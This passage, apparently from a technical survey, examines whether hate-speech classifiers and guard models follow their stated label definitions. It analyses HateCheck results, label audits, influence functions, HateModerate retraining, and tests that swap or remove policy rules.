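HateXplain's results fit the rival explanation. A model that had learned a distorted version of the definition should fail on some aspects and pass others, but these models missed hate of nearly every kind. The problem isn't limited to templates, though, because the HateXplain models also recognised less hate than the others in four of their five cross-dataset tests and tied for second lowest in the fifth. They seem to miss hate in almost any text unlike their own training data. Models often transfer badly even between the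 three datasets that consist of tweets, where short template sentences can't be the cause. For example, the Davidson models recognised 2.8% of the hate in the Waseem and Hovy tweets.

Röttger and colleagues provide more direct evidence against a simple version of the rival explanation. They also trained their two BERT models on the Davidson and Founta tweets, but both models got around 90% of the cases like "I hate [group]" right. Training on tweets therefore doesn't prevent a model from recognising hate in template sentences. Part of that success probably comes from the models flagging text readily, since their training merged the other classes and gave extra weight to hateful tweets. This also affects how to interpret Khurana and colleagues' results, because the same dataset can produce models with very different HateCheck scores depending on how developers train them. A low score therefore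 reflects both the dataset and the training method.

The best evidence for a real mismatch comes from comparing cases built from the same templates. Only the group name varies, so style alone can't explain a difference. The figures below, from Röttger and colleagues, show the share of each group's 421 cases, both hateful and harmless, that each model classified correctly.

| Group named in the template | BERT trained on Davidson | BERT trained on Founta |
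| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% |

The Founta definition names disability and gender alongside race, religion and sexual orientation, but the model was right half as often on content about disabled people as on content about gay people. Perhaps the training tweets rarely mention disabled people, which would explain the mismatch, but the model would still not match the definition. The Davidson model's weakness on content about women fits the Davidson annotators' leniency towards sexist terms. This less clearly violates the dataset's definition, which doesn't list any groups.

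By the same reasoning, style doesn't explain why the Dynamically Generated models flagged statements about white people but not statements about men. It also doesn't fully explain why the Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech models recognised violence but did worse on other aspects, although violent words may be stronger cues in any kind of text.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations more cleanly by testing the same aspect in both kinds of text. They would tag the dataset's own held-out posts by aspect, derive labels from the definition, and compare the scores with those on HateCheck. If a model catches 85% of group insults in held-out tweets but 45% in templates, the style is the likely cause. If it catches 45% in both, it hasn't learned that group insults count as hate speech. Finding enough tweets would be difficult. A tenth of the Davidson data, the usual size of a test set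 in *DEFVERIFY*, contains only about 143 tweets labelled as hate speech, and some aspects would have only a handful. Tweets that annotators wrongly labelled harmless would add to that number, but only if the evaluator also relabels the much larger non-hateful part.

A team could also relabel a tweet dataset strictly by the dataset's own definition, train one model on the old labels and one on the new, and run both on HateCheck. If both models failed equally, better labels wouldn't be enough to overcome the difference in style between the tweets and HateCheck's test cases. If the model trained on the new labels did much better, the original labels would be at least partly responsible for the other model's failures.

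A third option is to train the model on the style without teaching it the aspect being tested. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding some HateCheck cases to the training data to find the source of a weakness. To test stereotypes, for instance, an evaluator could add template sentences containing threats, neutral statements and harmless swearing, but no stereotypes. If the model then recognised stereotypes, it had probably already learned to do so from the dataset, and the unfamiliar style had caused its earlier errors. If it improved on everything else but still missed stereotypes, it more likely hadn't learned to recognise them from the dataset.

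### Why the Dynamically Generated models did better

The best-performing dataset is also the one most closely connected to the test, HateCheck. Two of its four creators, Vidgen and Waseem, also worked on HateCheck, and the two teams wrote their sentences during overlapping periods in late 2020. Like HateCheck, the dataset consists entirely of sentences that people wrote for the purpose.

Some of those sentences also follow similar patterns. In the second of four rounds, Vidgen and colleagues gave their annotators a list of ways to trick a classifier, including rhetorical questions, quotations that condemn hate, swearing without a target and abuse of individuals. HateCheck has a test for each of these. In the same round, several annotators entered statements using the template "[group] are [negative attribute]", which is also common in HateCheck. Vidgen and colleagues then banned templates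 because the model found them too easy, but kept the statements already entered.

Direct copying can't explain the results. Vidgen and colleagues found no exact matches between their dataset and HateCheck, and only 21 matches (0.05% of their dataset) after ignoring capital letters and punctuation. They still warned that HateCheck may not be fully independent of their data. A model can benefit from having seen a sentence pattern in training even if the words differ.

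Their own models give some idea of when the advantage appeared. The first, trained on 468,928 posts from 11 earlier datasets, including Davidson and Founta, classified 60% of HateCheck correctly. The second was also trained on the first round of new sentences, which annotators wrote before they received the list of tricks. It classified 91% of the hateful cases correctly but only 67% of the others, fewer than the first model. The final model reached 95% and 93%. The high accuracy on hateful cases therefore came before the second round, although 65% of the first round's sentences were hateful, which may have made the second model more likely to label sentences hateful. The large improvement on harmless cases came later, after annotators had started writing sentences like HateCheck's and making small edits that turned hateful sentences into harmless ones. These results can't separate the effect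 of the edits from that of the shared patterns.

The cross-dataset results show that resemblance to HateCheck isn't the whole explanation. Models trained only on the Dynamically Generated data recognised 67% to 90% of the hate in the three tweet datasets, whose style is quite different. False alarms could fully account for these rates only if they were extremely common, but the models correctly left most of the 285 offensive items unflagged.

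Size and class balance are two further candidates. The training set has 32,924 posts, more than half of them hateful, whereas only about 6% of Davidson's tweets are. To test whether this mattered, Khurana and colleagues trained fBERT on two reduced versions:

| Training set | Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 17,740 | 15,184 | 54% |
| Small | 7,537 | 6,463 | 54% |
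| Imbalanced | 1,687 | 15,184 | 10% |

The small version did slightly worse than the original overall. The imbalanced version recognised clearly less hate in the other datasets, but its results on HateCheck didn't fall significantly. The imbalanced version had about as few hateful examples as the Davidson data, so neither size nor balance can explain most of the advantage on HateCheck. The remaining possible explanations are the resemblance between the sentences, the minimal edits, and the more careful labelling by trained annotators. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

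For the other datasets, Khurana and colleagues conclude that a model needs many hateful examples. But the imbalanced version had about a tenth as many hateful posts, and they also made up a much smaller share of the total. Testing a third version with 1,687 posts of each kind would show which change matters. If it did as well as the original, a team with few hateful posts could get most of the benefit by discarding some of its harmless ones.

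## Finding and repairing the cause of a mismatch

When a classifier fails on some aspect of its dataset's definition, the right repair depends on why it failed. More training data helps if the aspect was missing, but not if annotators keep labelling it wrongly. There are four main causes:

| Cause | What an investigator would observe | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training data lacks the aspect | Few or no training items show it | Collect or write more items |
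| Annotators labelled it against the definition | Many items show it, but their labels often differ from those the definition requires | Relabel the items and retrain |
| The labels are right but the model didn't learn the aspect | Many items show it with correct labels, but the model still gets new ones wrong | Add contrasting examples, or change the model or training method |
| The tester misread the definition | A second reader, or the dataset's creators, derive a different label for the test items | Correct the test and leave the model alone |

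If the labels are right, running the model on its training items helps narrow down the cause. If the model gets them wrong, it hasn't fitted the data well enough. If it gets them right but fails on new items, it has memorised the training items or relies on a cue that the new items lack.

### Keyword searches in the training data

In the last step of *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana and colleagues looked for the causes of some of the failures they had found. They searched the training data for words related to the failed aspect, most of them from HateCheck, and counted how many of the matching items had each label.

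The Waseem and Hovy models missed hate against women and trans people. Only 0.8% of the training data mentions "trans", which is about 108 tweets if the team used its usual 80% training split, and only two of those tweets are labelled sexist. Too little data is therefore the most likely cause. The way the testers read the definition may also have contributed, because the published criteria mention sexism but not trans people, and Khurana and colleagues made their own choice to expect the label "sexist" for hate against trans people.

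A fifth of the dataset is labelled sexist, so hate against women isn't missing. But several of those tweets contain "I'm not sexist", "Call me sexist" or "#sexist". A model could learn these phrases as cues and then miss "women are useless", which contains none of them. Khurana and colleagues don't report how common the phrases are, so this is only a plausible explanation. They also found some clear labelling errors, such as a racism label on a statement that women must be obedient.

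For race, the same search found the word "black" in only 64 tweets, 11 of them labelled racist. About 12% of the dataset is labelled racist, so most of its racist tweets must be about other groups or use other words.

The Dynamically Generated models wrongly flagged statements about white people. In the training data, 746 items containing "white" are labelled hateful and 394 are not. The 746 labels may well be correct even though the definition excludes white people as targets, because many of the items express white superiority, and "white people are better than [group]" attacks the other group. But 65% of items containing "white" are labelled hateful, compared with 54% of the whole training set. The share for "man" is 46%, and the models did not flag statements about men. This fits a model that learned to associate the word "white" with hate without learning who the target was. Confirming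 this would require sorting the 746 items by the group they attack.

The Measuring Hate Speech models missed hate against men. Of the 528 training comments that mention "men", 120 are labelled hateful. One comment that calls men trash is labelled hateful, while two others that do so are not. Khurana and colleagues treat this as inconsistent annotation, but there are other explanations. The hateful comment also contains a swear word and calls men disgusting, which could have pushed its score over the threshold that separates the two classes. In their table, the team also lists group insults as "unmentioned" for this dataset, so on that reading the definition doesn't settle whether "men are trash" is hateful. It might count as dehumanisation, which the definition covers.

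Keyword searches are quick, but they miss attacks that don't use the keyword, such as "they belong in the kitchen", and return irrelevant uses, such as "a black car". They also can't identify the target of an attack or show which items influenced the model. Khurana and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest influence functions as a next step.

### Tracing a prediction to training items

An influence function estimates how much a single training item affected a prediction, without retraining the model. Koh and Liang applied this idea from statistics to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). If *z* is a training item and *t* is a test item, removing *z* from the training data changes the model's loss on *t* by approximately

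(1/*n*) ∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of training items and L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a given label. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes with small changes in the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters.

Suppose a model wrongly flags "white people are useless". An investigator can measure the loss on this sentence against the label "hateful" and rank the training items by the formula. A large positive value means removing the item would make the model less likely to flag the sentence. If the top items are correctly labelled statements of white superiority, the model has learned a misleading cue. If they are insults to white people labelled hateful, the labels contradict the definition. The formula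 is only a rough approximation for neural networks, so it's worth checking the result by removing the top items and retraining.

Influence can also help people find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam-classification training set of 4,147 emails, then ranked each email by its influence on the model's loss on that same email. A simulated reviewer who checked emails in this order repaired the data faster than one who checked those with the highest loss or chose emails at random. However, the flipped labels were random errors. If annotators consistently mislabel insults to one group, the wrong labels agree with one another, so removing any one of those items changes little and this ranking would probably miss them.

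An investigator can avoid this problem by starting from test items whose correct label is known. *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (2020) did this for veiled offensive remarks, which toxicity classifiers tend to overlook. Of 10,000 training items labelled non-offensive, about 2,000 were veiled offensive remarks. The researchers used other veiled remarks as probes to find the training items that most influenced the model's output on them. Flipping the labels of all the top-ranked items improved detection more than correcting only the wrong ones, but it mislabels harmless items and may cause false alarms. If the goal is to make a model follow a definition, a person should therefore read each item before changing its label.

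### Relabelling a sample from the definition

The most direct way to find wrong labels is to audit a sample of the training data. Two people independently label each item from the stated definition, without seeing the old label or the model's output, and set aside items that the definition doesn't settle. The auditors then compare three labels for each remaining item. If the definition requires "hateful", there are four possible results:

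| Dataset's label | Model's output | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hateful | hateful | no mismatch |
| hateful | not hateful | the model didn't learn from a correct label |
| not hateful | not hateful | the label contradicts the definition and the model copied the error |
| not hateful | hateful | the label is wrong but the model didn't copy the error |

Each item should be classified by a version of the model trained without it, because a model can memorise the labels of its training data. One way is to divide the data into five parts, train on four and classify the fifth, and repeat until every part has been classified.

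If the auditors have misread the definition, they will also find many items on which the label and the model agree with each other but not with the auditors. A second auditor helps somewhat, but both may misread the definition in the same way. It is worth sending a few examples to the dataset's creators before relabelling thousands of items.

A purely random sample contains few items for a rare aspect, so auditors should take extra items that match relevant keywords. They still need some that don't match. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 items, of which 400 match. The auditors check 200 of these and find 60 wrong labels, then check 400 of the other 19,600 and find four:

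| Part of the dataset | Items | Error rate in sample | Estimated wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches a keyword | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Doesn't match | 19,600 | 1% | 196 |

Most of the estimated errors are outside the keyword matches, even though the error rate there is far lower. That estimate is uncertain, since the Wilson interval for four errors in 400 items corresponds to about 75 to 500 wrong labels.

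Auditors can be more likely to agree with the old labels when they see them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) is a benchmark for image classifiers that have to follow a given policy. People who labelled its items without seeing the benchmark's answers gave the same answers 88% of the time on one part and 90% on the other. Reviewers who saw the answers and judged whether they were reasonable accepted 95% on both parts. Some of the gap probably comes from mistakes by the people who labelled blind, but reviewers may also accept an answer they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

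### CourtGuard's label audit

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, audited several datasets used to test guard models, most of which contain chatbot responses rather than social media posts. CourtGuard is a system of language models that retrieves passages from a written policy. One model argues that a response breaks the policy, another argues that it doesn't, and a third decides.

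The team reviewed cases in which CourtGuard's verdict differed from the dataset's label. It flipped a label only if all three human auditors agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. The flip rate was 14.67% for BeaverTails, a set of question-and-answer pairs, and 14.44% for ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots.

These rates don't measure how often the labels are wrong. The auditors saw CourtGuard's reasoning, which may have persuaded them to accept doubtful flips. They also reviewed only disagreements, so they couldn't find errors that CourtGuard shared with the dataset. Requiring all three to agree makes the audit stricter but doesn't solve either problem.

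The direction of the flips is also unclear. Suleymanov and colleagues write that they focused on content that CourtGuard had flagged as a violation despite a safe label. ShieldGemma 9B rarely flags anything, yet its accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 18% to 33% after the audit. That suggests most of the BeaverTails flips went from unsafe to safe.

The corrected labels have limited use for comparing CourtGuard with other systems, because each flip moves the label towards CourtGuard's verdict. With these labels, the average accuracy of CourtGuard's best version rose from 87% to 92%. The accuracy of WildGuard, a guard model that had no part in the audit, also rose, from 86% to 90%, which is some evidence that many of the flips were reasonable.

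Suleymanov and colleagues caution that a flip may not mean the benchmark was wrong. They judged every dataset by policies from OpenAI and the industry consortium MLCommons, although the datasets were built for different purposes. HarmBench, for example, records whether an attack made a model produce a clear instance of a harmful behaviour. A response that gives only partial help with the behaviour could fail that test but still break the policies. Such a flip shows that the two definitions differ. To find out whether a dataset's labels follow its own definition, auditors have to relabel the items by that definition.

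### Building tests from Facebook's policy

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HateModerate*, started from a written policy and collected items to fit it. They used Facebook's 41 hate speech guidelines from November 2022, which have four tiers of severity. The guidelines are specific: one bans comparing people to insects, and another bans advertising services that claim to change someone's sexual orientation. The team built a test suite for each guideline in six steps:

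1. Annotators searched existing datasets for hateful examples that matched the guideline, aiming for at least 200.
2. Where they found too few, they wrote more or generated them with GPT-3. For the guideline on changing sexual orientation, they had found only three.
3. Sixteen other annotators checked the matches, and the team removed any example that one of them rejected.
4. A program searched the Dynamically Generated dataset for the non-hateful items most similar to the hateful ones.
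5. The team added more non-hateful items, such as supportive statements and posts that condemn hate, using GPT-3 for most of them.
6. Four more annotators checked that these items related to the guideline. A further check by GPT-4 and an annotator removed the roughly 3.6% that were in fact hateful.

The result was 7,704 items, 4,796 of them hateful. Annotators agreed much less on the hateful items (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, was 0.52) than on the others (0.81). Deciding which guideline a hateful post breaks therefore seems difficult even with the policy at hand.

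Zheng and colleagues tested four classifiers available in 2023: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, and two versions of RoBERTa, one from Facebook and one from Cardiff University. The table gives the average error rates of all four and those of OpenAI's classifier, which did best overall.

| Tier | Hateful items missed, average | OpenAI | Non-hateful items flagged, average | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
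| 1, such as dehumanisation and violence | 34% | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| 2, such as contempt | 34% | 30% | 52% | 24% |
| 3, such as exclusion from jobs | 59% | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 4, such as offers to change sexual orientation | 52% | 46% | 36% | 17% |

The classifiers missed more of the less severe content. One example was a claim that pregnant women shouldn't be promoted.

Zheng and colleagues ran a further experiment that helps identify the cause. They trained one model on nine earlier datasets plus Dynamically Generated items, and another on the same data plus the rest of the HateModerate training items. The table shows the share of hateful test items that each model missed for five of the guidelines.

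| Guideline | Matching items from the Dynamically Generated dataset | Missed by first model | Missed by second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offers to change sexual orientation | 3 | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| Economic exclusion | 7 | 46.6% | 2.3% |
| Treating people as objects | 17 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Comparing people to insects | 123 | 48.4% | 42.2% |
| Violent speech | 189 | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The training data had few items matching the first three guidelines, and adding more removed most of the errors, as one would expect if those aspects had been missing. But the first model already had many examples of insect comparisons, and further training data barely helped. An investigator would need to check how those examples are labelled and what cues the model uses.

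### Better conformity with almost the same accuracy

In their main retraining experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained three versions of RoBERTa. They trained the first on the nine earlier datasets, which contain about 150,000 posts. They added half of HateModerate for the second, and for the third they used fewer of the added hateful items to balance the two classes. They kept the other half of HateModerate for testing. The three original test sets were HatEval, HateXplain and HTPO, which is a set of tweets about the 2020 US presidential election.

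| Test set | Hateful missed: original | With HateModerate | Balanced | Non-hateful flagged: original | With HateModerate | Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateModerate | 45.4% | 22.2% | 28.1% | 40.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% |
| HateCheck | 44.2% | 18.5% | 29.7% | 20.5% | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| HatEval | 8.4% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 77.6% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| HTPO | 52.6% | 66.1% | 52.5% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
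| HateXplain | 15.7% | 15.9% | 16.8% | 31.5% | 26.2% | 26.6% |

The added items halved the share of policy violations that the model missed. But on the three original test sets, reported accuracy was unchanged for HatEval and HTPO and rose by only two percentage points for HateXplain. A developer who looked only at these scores would have had little reason to prefer the retrained model. The scores changed little because the original test sets contain few posts that depend on the added rules. These test sets also use their own definitions, so accuracy on them does not measure how well a model follows Facebook's policy.

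Retraining also made the model worse at detecting hate in HTPO, which the overall error rate did not show. The model missed 66.1% of the hateful tweets, up from 52.6%, but the reported error rate stayed at 9.0%. The error rates for the two classes imply an overall rate of about 9.8%, so the 9.0% is probably a mistake. Even at 9.8%, the overall rate would have risen by less than one point, because only about a tenth of the tweets are hateful. The rise of 13.5 percentage points in missed hate therefore adds about 1.3 points to the total, and the fall in wrongly flagged tweets offsets part of that. The balanced version avoided this problem.

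Retraining also had side effects within the policy. The estimated probability that a sentence calling Middle Eastern people selfish is hateful rose from 0.1% to 74.8%, an improvement under Facebook's rule against attacks on a group's character. But the estimate for a sentence calling gay people ugly and using a derogatory term fell from 98.6% to 21.8%. On HateCheck, the model wrongly flagged 67% of reclaimed slurs about women, up from 47%. After one aspect is repaired, all the others therefore need to be retested.

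### Training on the test items

Once developers train on part of a diagnostic set, the rest becomes a weaker test. The two halves of HateModerate share annotators, search terms and generation prompts, so a model can improve on the second half by learning features of the collection unrelated to the policy. In addition, 905 of the 7,704 items are repeats of sentences that match several guidelines, so a random split that treats copies as separate items will put some sentences in both halves.

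HateCheck isn't a fully independent test of the retrained model either, although Zheng and colleagues use it as one. HateModerate includes 457 items from HateCheck. Unless the team removed them, about half of these, or around 6% of HateCheck's 3,728 cases, would have been in the training data. Exact copies can't account for most of the improvement, but HateCheck reuses templates across seven groups, so training on "[group] are disgusting" for one group could teach a model the answer for the other six.

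Developers who want to train on diagnostic items should keep all copies of a sentence, and all versions of a template, on the same side of the train-test split. A safer test uses new items, written from the same policy by other people after training. If the classifier receives only the post, the new items should cover the same guidelines in different words, since it can't be expected to apply a rule that never appeared in its training data.

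## Changing the definition while the content stays the same

When a written definition changes, a classifier that applies it must change its output on every post whose correct label changes, and on no others. In a definition-change test, the evaluator runs the classifier on the same posts under two definitions, A and B, and compares the outputs with the labels each definition requires. Those labels can come from a diagnostic set relabelled by aspect.

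Suppose definition A covers insults to dominant groups and definition B excludes them. Three models are right on all four of the posts below under A. Under B, they give these outputs:

| Post | Required under A | Required under B | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Men are useless." | hateful | not hateful | not hateful | hateful | not hateful |
| "Women are useless." | hateful | hateful | hateful | hateful | not hateful |
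| "Someone should beat up [group]." | hateful | hateful | hateful | hateful | hateful |
| "I love [group]." | not hateful | not hateful | not hateful | not hateful | not hateful |

Model 1 follows the new definition. Model 2 gives the same outputs as before, and Model 3 changes too much, no longer flagging any insults. Models 2 and 3 both score 75% under B, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. An evaluator should instead report how often the output changes as required on affected posts (0% for Model 2, 100% for Model 3) and how often it changes on unaffected posts (0% for Model 2, one in three for Model 3).

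Scoring the affected posts separately also prevents the others from hiding a failure, as they can in any overall score.

### Swapping definitions between labels

One way to change a label's definition is to swap it with another label's while keeping the label names the same. For example, a tester could swap the definitions of "offensive" and "normal" for a classifier that must choose between those two labels and "hate speech". "You are useless" fits the original definition of "offensive", which now belongs to "normal". A model that follows the definitions must therefore answer "normal", while one that relies on what the label names usually mean will still answer "offensive".

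In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) proposed this test for codebooks, the documents in which political scientists define their categories. Codebooks can define the same word differently. For instance, one project counts rallies in support of a person as protests, and another excludes them. Halterman and Keith wanted to know whether language models applied the codebook's definition or one they had already learned. They also proposed a gentler version, which replaces the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". This removes the familiar name without making the prompt contradict itself.

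They ran both tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models, using a dataset of reports on political violence in Pakistan. Both models did worse with neutral or swapped labels than with the original ones. A manual review of Mistral's errors on party manifestos showed the same problem. The model applied the label for support of welfare to a sentence about education funding, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category.

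*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) includes a hate speech dataset, HateXplain. Its three labels can be paired with their three definitions in six ways, one of which is correct. The paper compares each model's score under the correct pairing with its average score over the other five. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

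Mohammadi and colleagues appear to have scored every run against the original labels, since they treat a lower score after swapping as a sign that the model used the definitions. They don't state how low a model that followed the definitions would score, but we can estimate it. In three of the five wrong combinations, two definitions trade places and one stays, while in the other two, all three move. If the classes are equally large and the model's errors are spread evenly, a model that follows the definitions scores 0 in the first kind and minus half its normal score in the second, which averages to minus one fifth of its normal score across all five.

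| Model | Correct definitions | Swapped definitions | Estimate if it followed the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| Phi-3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

GPT-4's score moved about 30% of the way towards the estimate, LLaMA-3's about 16% and Phi-3's about 58%. Mistral-7B was so close to chance with the correct definitions that its result means little. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models generally follow the definitions in the prompt over what they learned in training. Their HateXplain figures fit that conclusion for Phi-3 at most.

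### Fine-tuning and adherence to the definition

Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples, may improve a model's ordinary scores even if the model doesn't follow the definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning also makes a model follow the definition more closely. They used political texts: news reports on American protests, the reports on violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos.

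For each dataset, they made ten rearrangements of the codebook in which every definition moved to a different label. They ran each one on the same 1,000 documents and sorted the answers by whether they matched the label that now carried the relevant definition, the original label, or neither. Mistral-7B gave these results before fine-tuning, averaged over the ten rearrangements:

| Dataset | Labels in the codebook | Matches the moved definition | Matches the original label | Another valid label | Invalid answer |
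| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Picking one of the eight protest labels at random would match the moved definition 12.5% of the time, slightly more often than Mistral did. On the other two datasets, random picks would match about 8% and 2% of the time, and Mistral did only a little better. The swap is not the only reason Mistral chose other labels so often, because it also makes many errors with the correct codebook.

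Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset's human labels, producing six models. They repeated the test with the same documents and rearrangements. Ordinary F1 improved for all six models. The table shows how agreement changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and dataset | Change in matches with the moved definition | Change in matches with the original label |
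| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, protests | −3.9 (−8.1 to −0.3) | +10.8 (6.9 to 15.4) |
| Mistral, violence | −0.2 (−3.2 to 2.8) | +29.4 (24.1 to 34.5) |
| Mistral, manifestos | −0.1 (−1.0 to 0.7) | +7.8 (5.9 to 9.6) |
| Llama, protests | −3.0 (−4.8 to −1.2) | +9.9 (8.0 to 11.9) |
| Llama, violence | +1.2 (−4.0 to 5.7) | +19.0 (14.4 to 23.1) |
| Llama, manifestos | +2.0 (0.7 to 3.2) | +4.6 (2.5 to 6.7) |

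Matches with the original label rose in every case, and in each of the 60 comparisons for a single rearrangement. Matches with the moved definition clearly rose in only one case, by two points. A developer who tracked only F1 would have seen six successes. This is probably because the original labels and definitions always agree during this kind of training, so a model can learn the labels without using the definitions.

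The result is strong for these models, but they all date from 2023 or 2024, and Mishra and colleagues didn't test any of the leading models of 2026. Size alone didn't solve the problem at that time. In a smaller test with 200 documents and one rearrangement, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B matched the moved definition on 24.5% of the protest and violence reports and on none of the manifesto sentences.

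### Labelled examples in the prompt

Many guard-model prompts contain labelled examples as well as a policy, and the two can conflict after someone edits the policy. Mishra and colleagues tested this by swapping only two definitions, such as those of assassination and terrorism, and adding examples similar to the document. The scores below, for Llama-3.3-70B on the reports from Pakistan, measure agreement with the swapped definitions, except in the first row, where nothing was swapped.

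| Definitions | Labels on the examples | Weighted F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 0.81 |
| Swapped | No examples | 0.56 |
| Swapped | Original | 0.39 |
| Swapped | Swapped to match | 0.79 |

Without examples, the model followed the two-label swap to a considerable extent. Adding examples with the old labels made it follow the swap less, and relabelling those examples restored nearly all of the original performance. A platform that rewrites its policy but leaves old examples in the prompt may therefore keep enforcing the old policy.

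The label names also had an effect, which varied by dataset. With swapped definitions and old examples, replacing the familiar names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's F1 from 0.22 to 0.48 on the protest reports, but only from 0.37 to 0.40 on the violence reports. Words like "rally" and "march" are probably harder to separate from their everyday meaning.

### When the swapped definition is absurd

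A codebook with swapped definitions can look like a mistake. If the label "normal" carries the definition of hate speech, a careful human annotator might assume that someone had mixed up the lines and apply the labels as the author presumably intended. Keeping the original label is then a sensible response to a faulty instruction, and it doesn't show that the model would ignore a realistic policy change.

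Mohammadi and colleagues also tested definitions that were wrong. One, for a logic task, defined "contradiction" as a case in which the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 pointed out the inconsistency and declined to answer. A test that counts every refusal as a failure would penalise the model for pointing out the error.

Real policy changes usually move a boundary. A platform might start to count stereotypes, or stop counting insults to men, while "hateful" keeps roughly its usual meaning. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only the pairing of labels with definitions, not new boundaries. The test is most clearly useful for finding out how much a model relies on label names. For a moderation policy, an evaluator can learn more by changing one rule at a time.

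### Removing the rule that a post breaks

Suppose a policy has three rules: no insults to religious groups, no calls for violence and no advertising. The sentence "[Religious group] are useless" breaks only the first. If the evaluator deletes that rule, the correct verdict changes from unsafe to safe. A platform could actually adopt the shorter policy, unlike a swapped codebook.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) ran this test on three models, using items that break at least one rule in a list. Qwen3-4B is a small general-purpose language model, tested with and without written reasoning before its answer. DynaGuard-8B is a guard model trained to apply user-supplied rules.

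| Model | Verdict changed to safe after removal of the broken rule |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

The specialised model, DynaGuard, did worst. The policy still had some effect on its output, because all three models called almost everything safe when Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules. But DynaGuard's output seems to have depended mainly on whether rules were present, and too little on which rules they were. This resembles what Mishra and colleagues found for fine-tuning, although DynaGuard's training included many different policies.

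However, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy, which suggests that it missed many violations. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the 64% includes items that the model had never flagged. If it does, a model can get a high rate by rarely flagging anything. An evaluator should count only items that the model correctly flagged under the full policy, and report how many there were.

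If a post breaks two rules, the model should still flag it after one of them is removed from the definition. For example, "Someone should beat up [religious group], they are useless" breaks both the rule on insults and the one on violence. If the annotators recorded only the insult, a model that still flags the post after the insult rule is removed is right, but the test counts this as an error. Someone therefore has to check each item against the remaining rules.

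### Separating the rule from the edit

An edit to the prompt can change a classifier's verdict even when it doesn't change the meaning of the definition. Li and colleagues also put the same rules in reverse or random order, which should have no effect. Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts 80% of the time, or 89% with reasoning. DynaGuard-8B gave consistent verdicts 87% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Halterman and Keith had already found that every model they tested was sensitive to the order of the categories.

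Some of the 64% may therefore be a reaction to the prompt being edited at all. The reordering test used a different benchmark, so its figure can't validly be subtracted from the 64%. A better control is to delete an unrelated rule of similar length from the same prompts. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 posts, and deleting the rule they break changes 64 verdicts to safe, while deleting the rule on advertising changes 15. The difference of 49 percentage points is a fairer estimate of the rule's own effect.

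Halterman and Keith built controls of this kind into another of their tests. They added a note to a category stating that it doesn't apply to documents that discuss an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. This gives four combinations:

| | Original document | Document mentions elephants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original codebook | label applies | label applies |
| Codebook excludes elephants | label applies | label doesn't apply |

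Only the last combination should change the answer. Passing requires correct answers on all four, because a model that reacts to any strange sentence gets at least one of the other three wrong. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both did poorly. A moderation test could replace the arbitrary exception with one found in real policies. The note could exempt posts that quote an insult to condemn it, and the added text could turn an insult into such a quotation.

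Li and colleagues also used rule removal in a benchmark. They took DynaBench, whose items have an average of 13.8 rules each, and deleted the rules that the content broke from 30% of the unsafe items, which changed the correct label of those items to "safe". They also shuffled the rules for half of all items.

| Model | Accuracy on the original set | Accuracy on the edited set |
| --- | --- | --- |
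| Qwen3-4B | 56.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 67.4% | 65.0% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 71.8% | 59.5% |
| LPG-4B | 73.9% | 72.2% |

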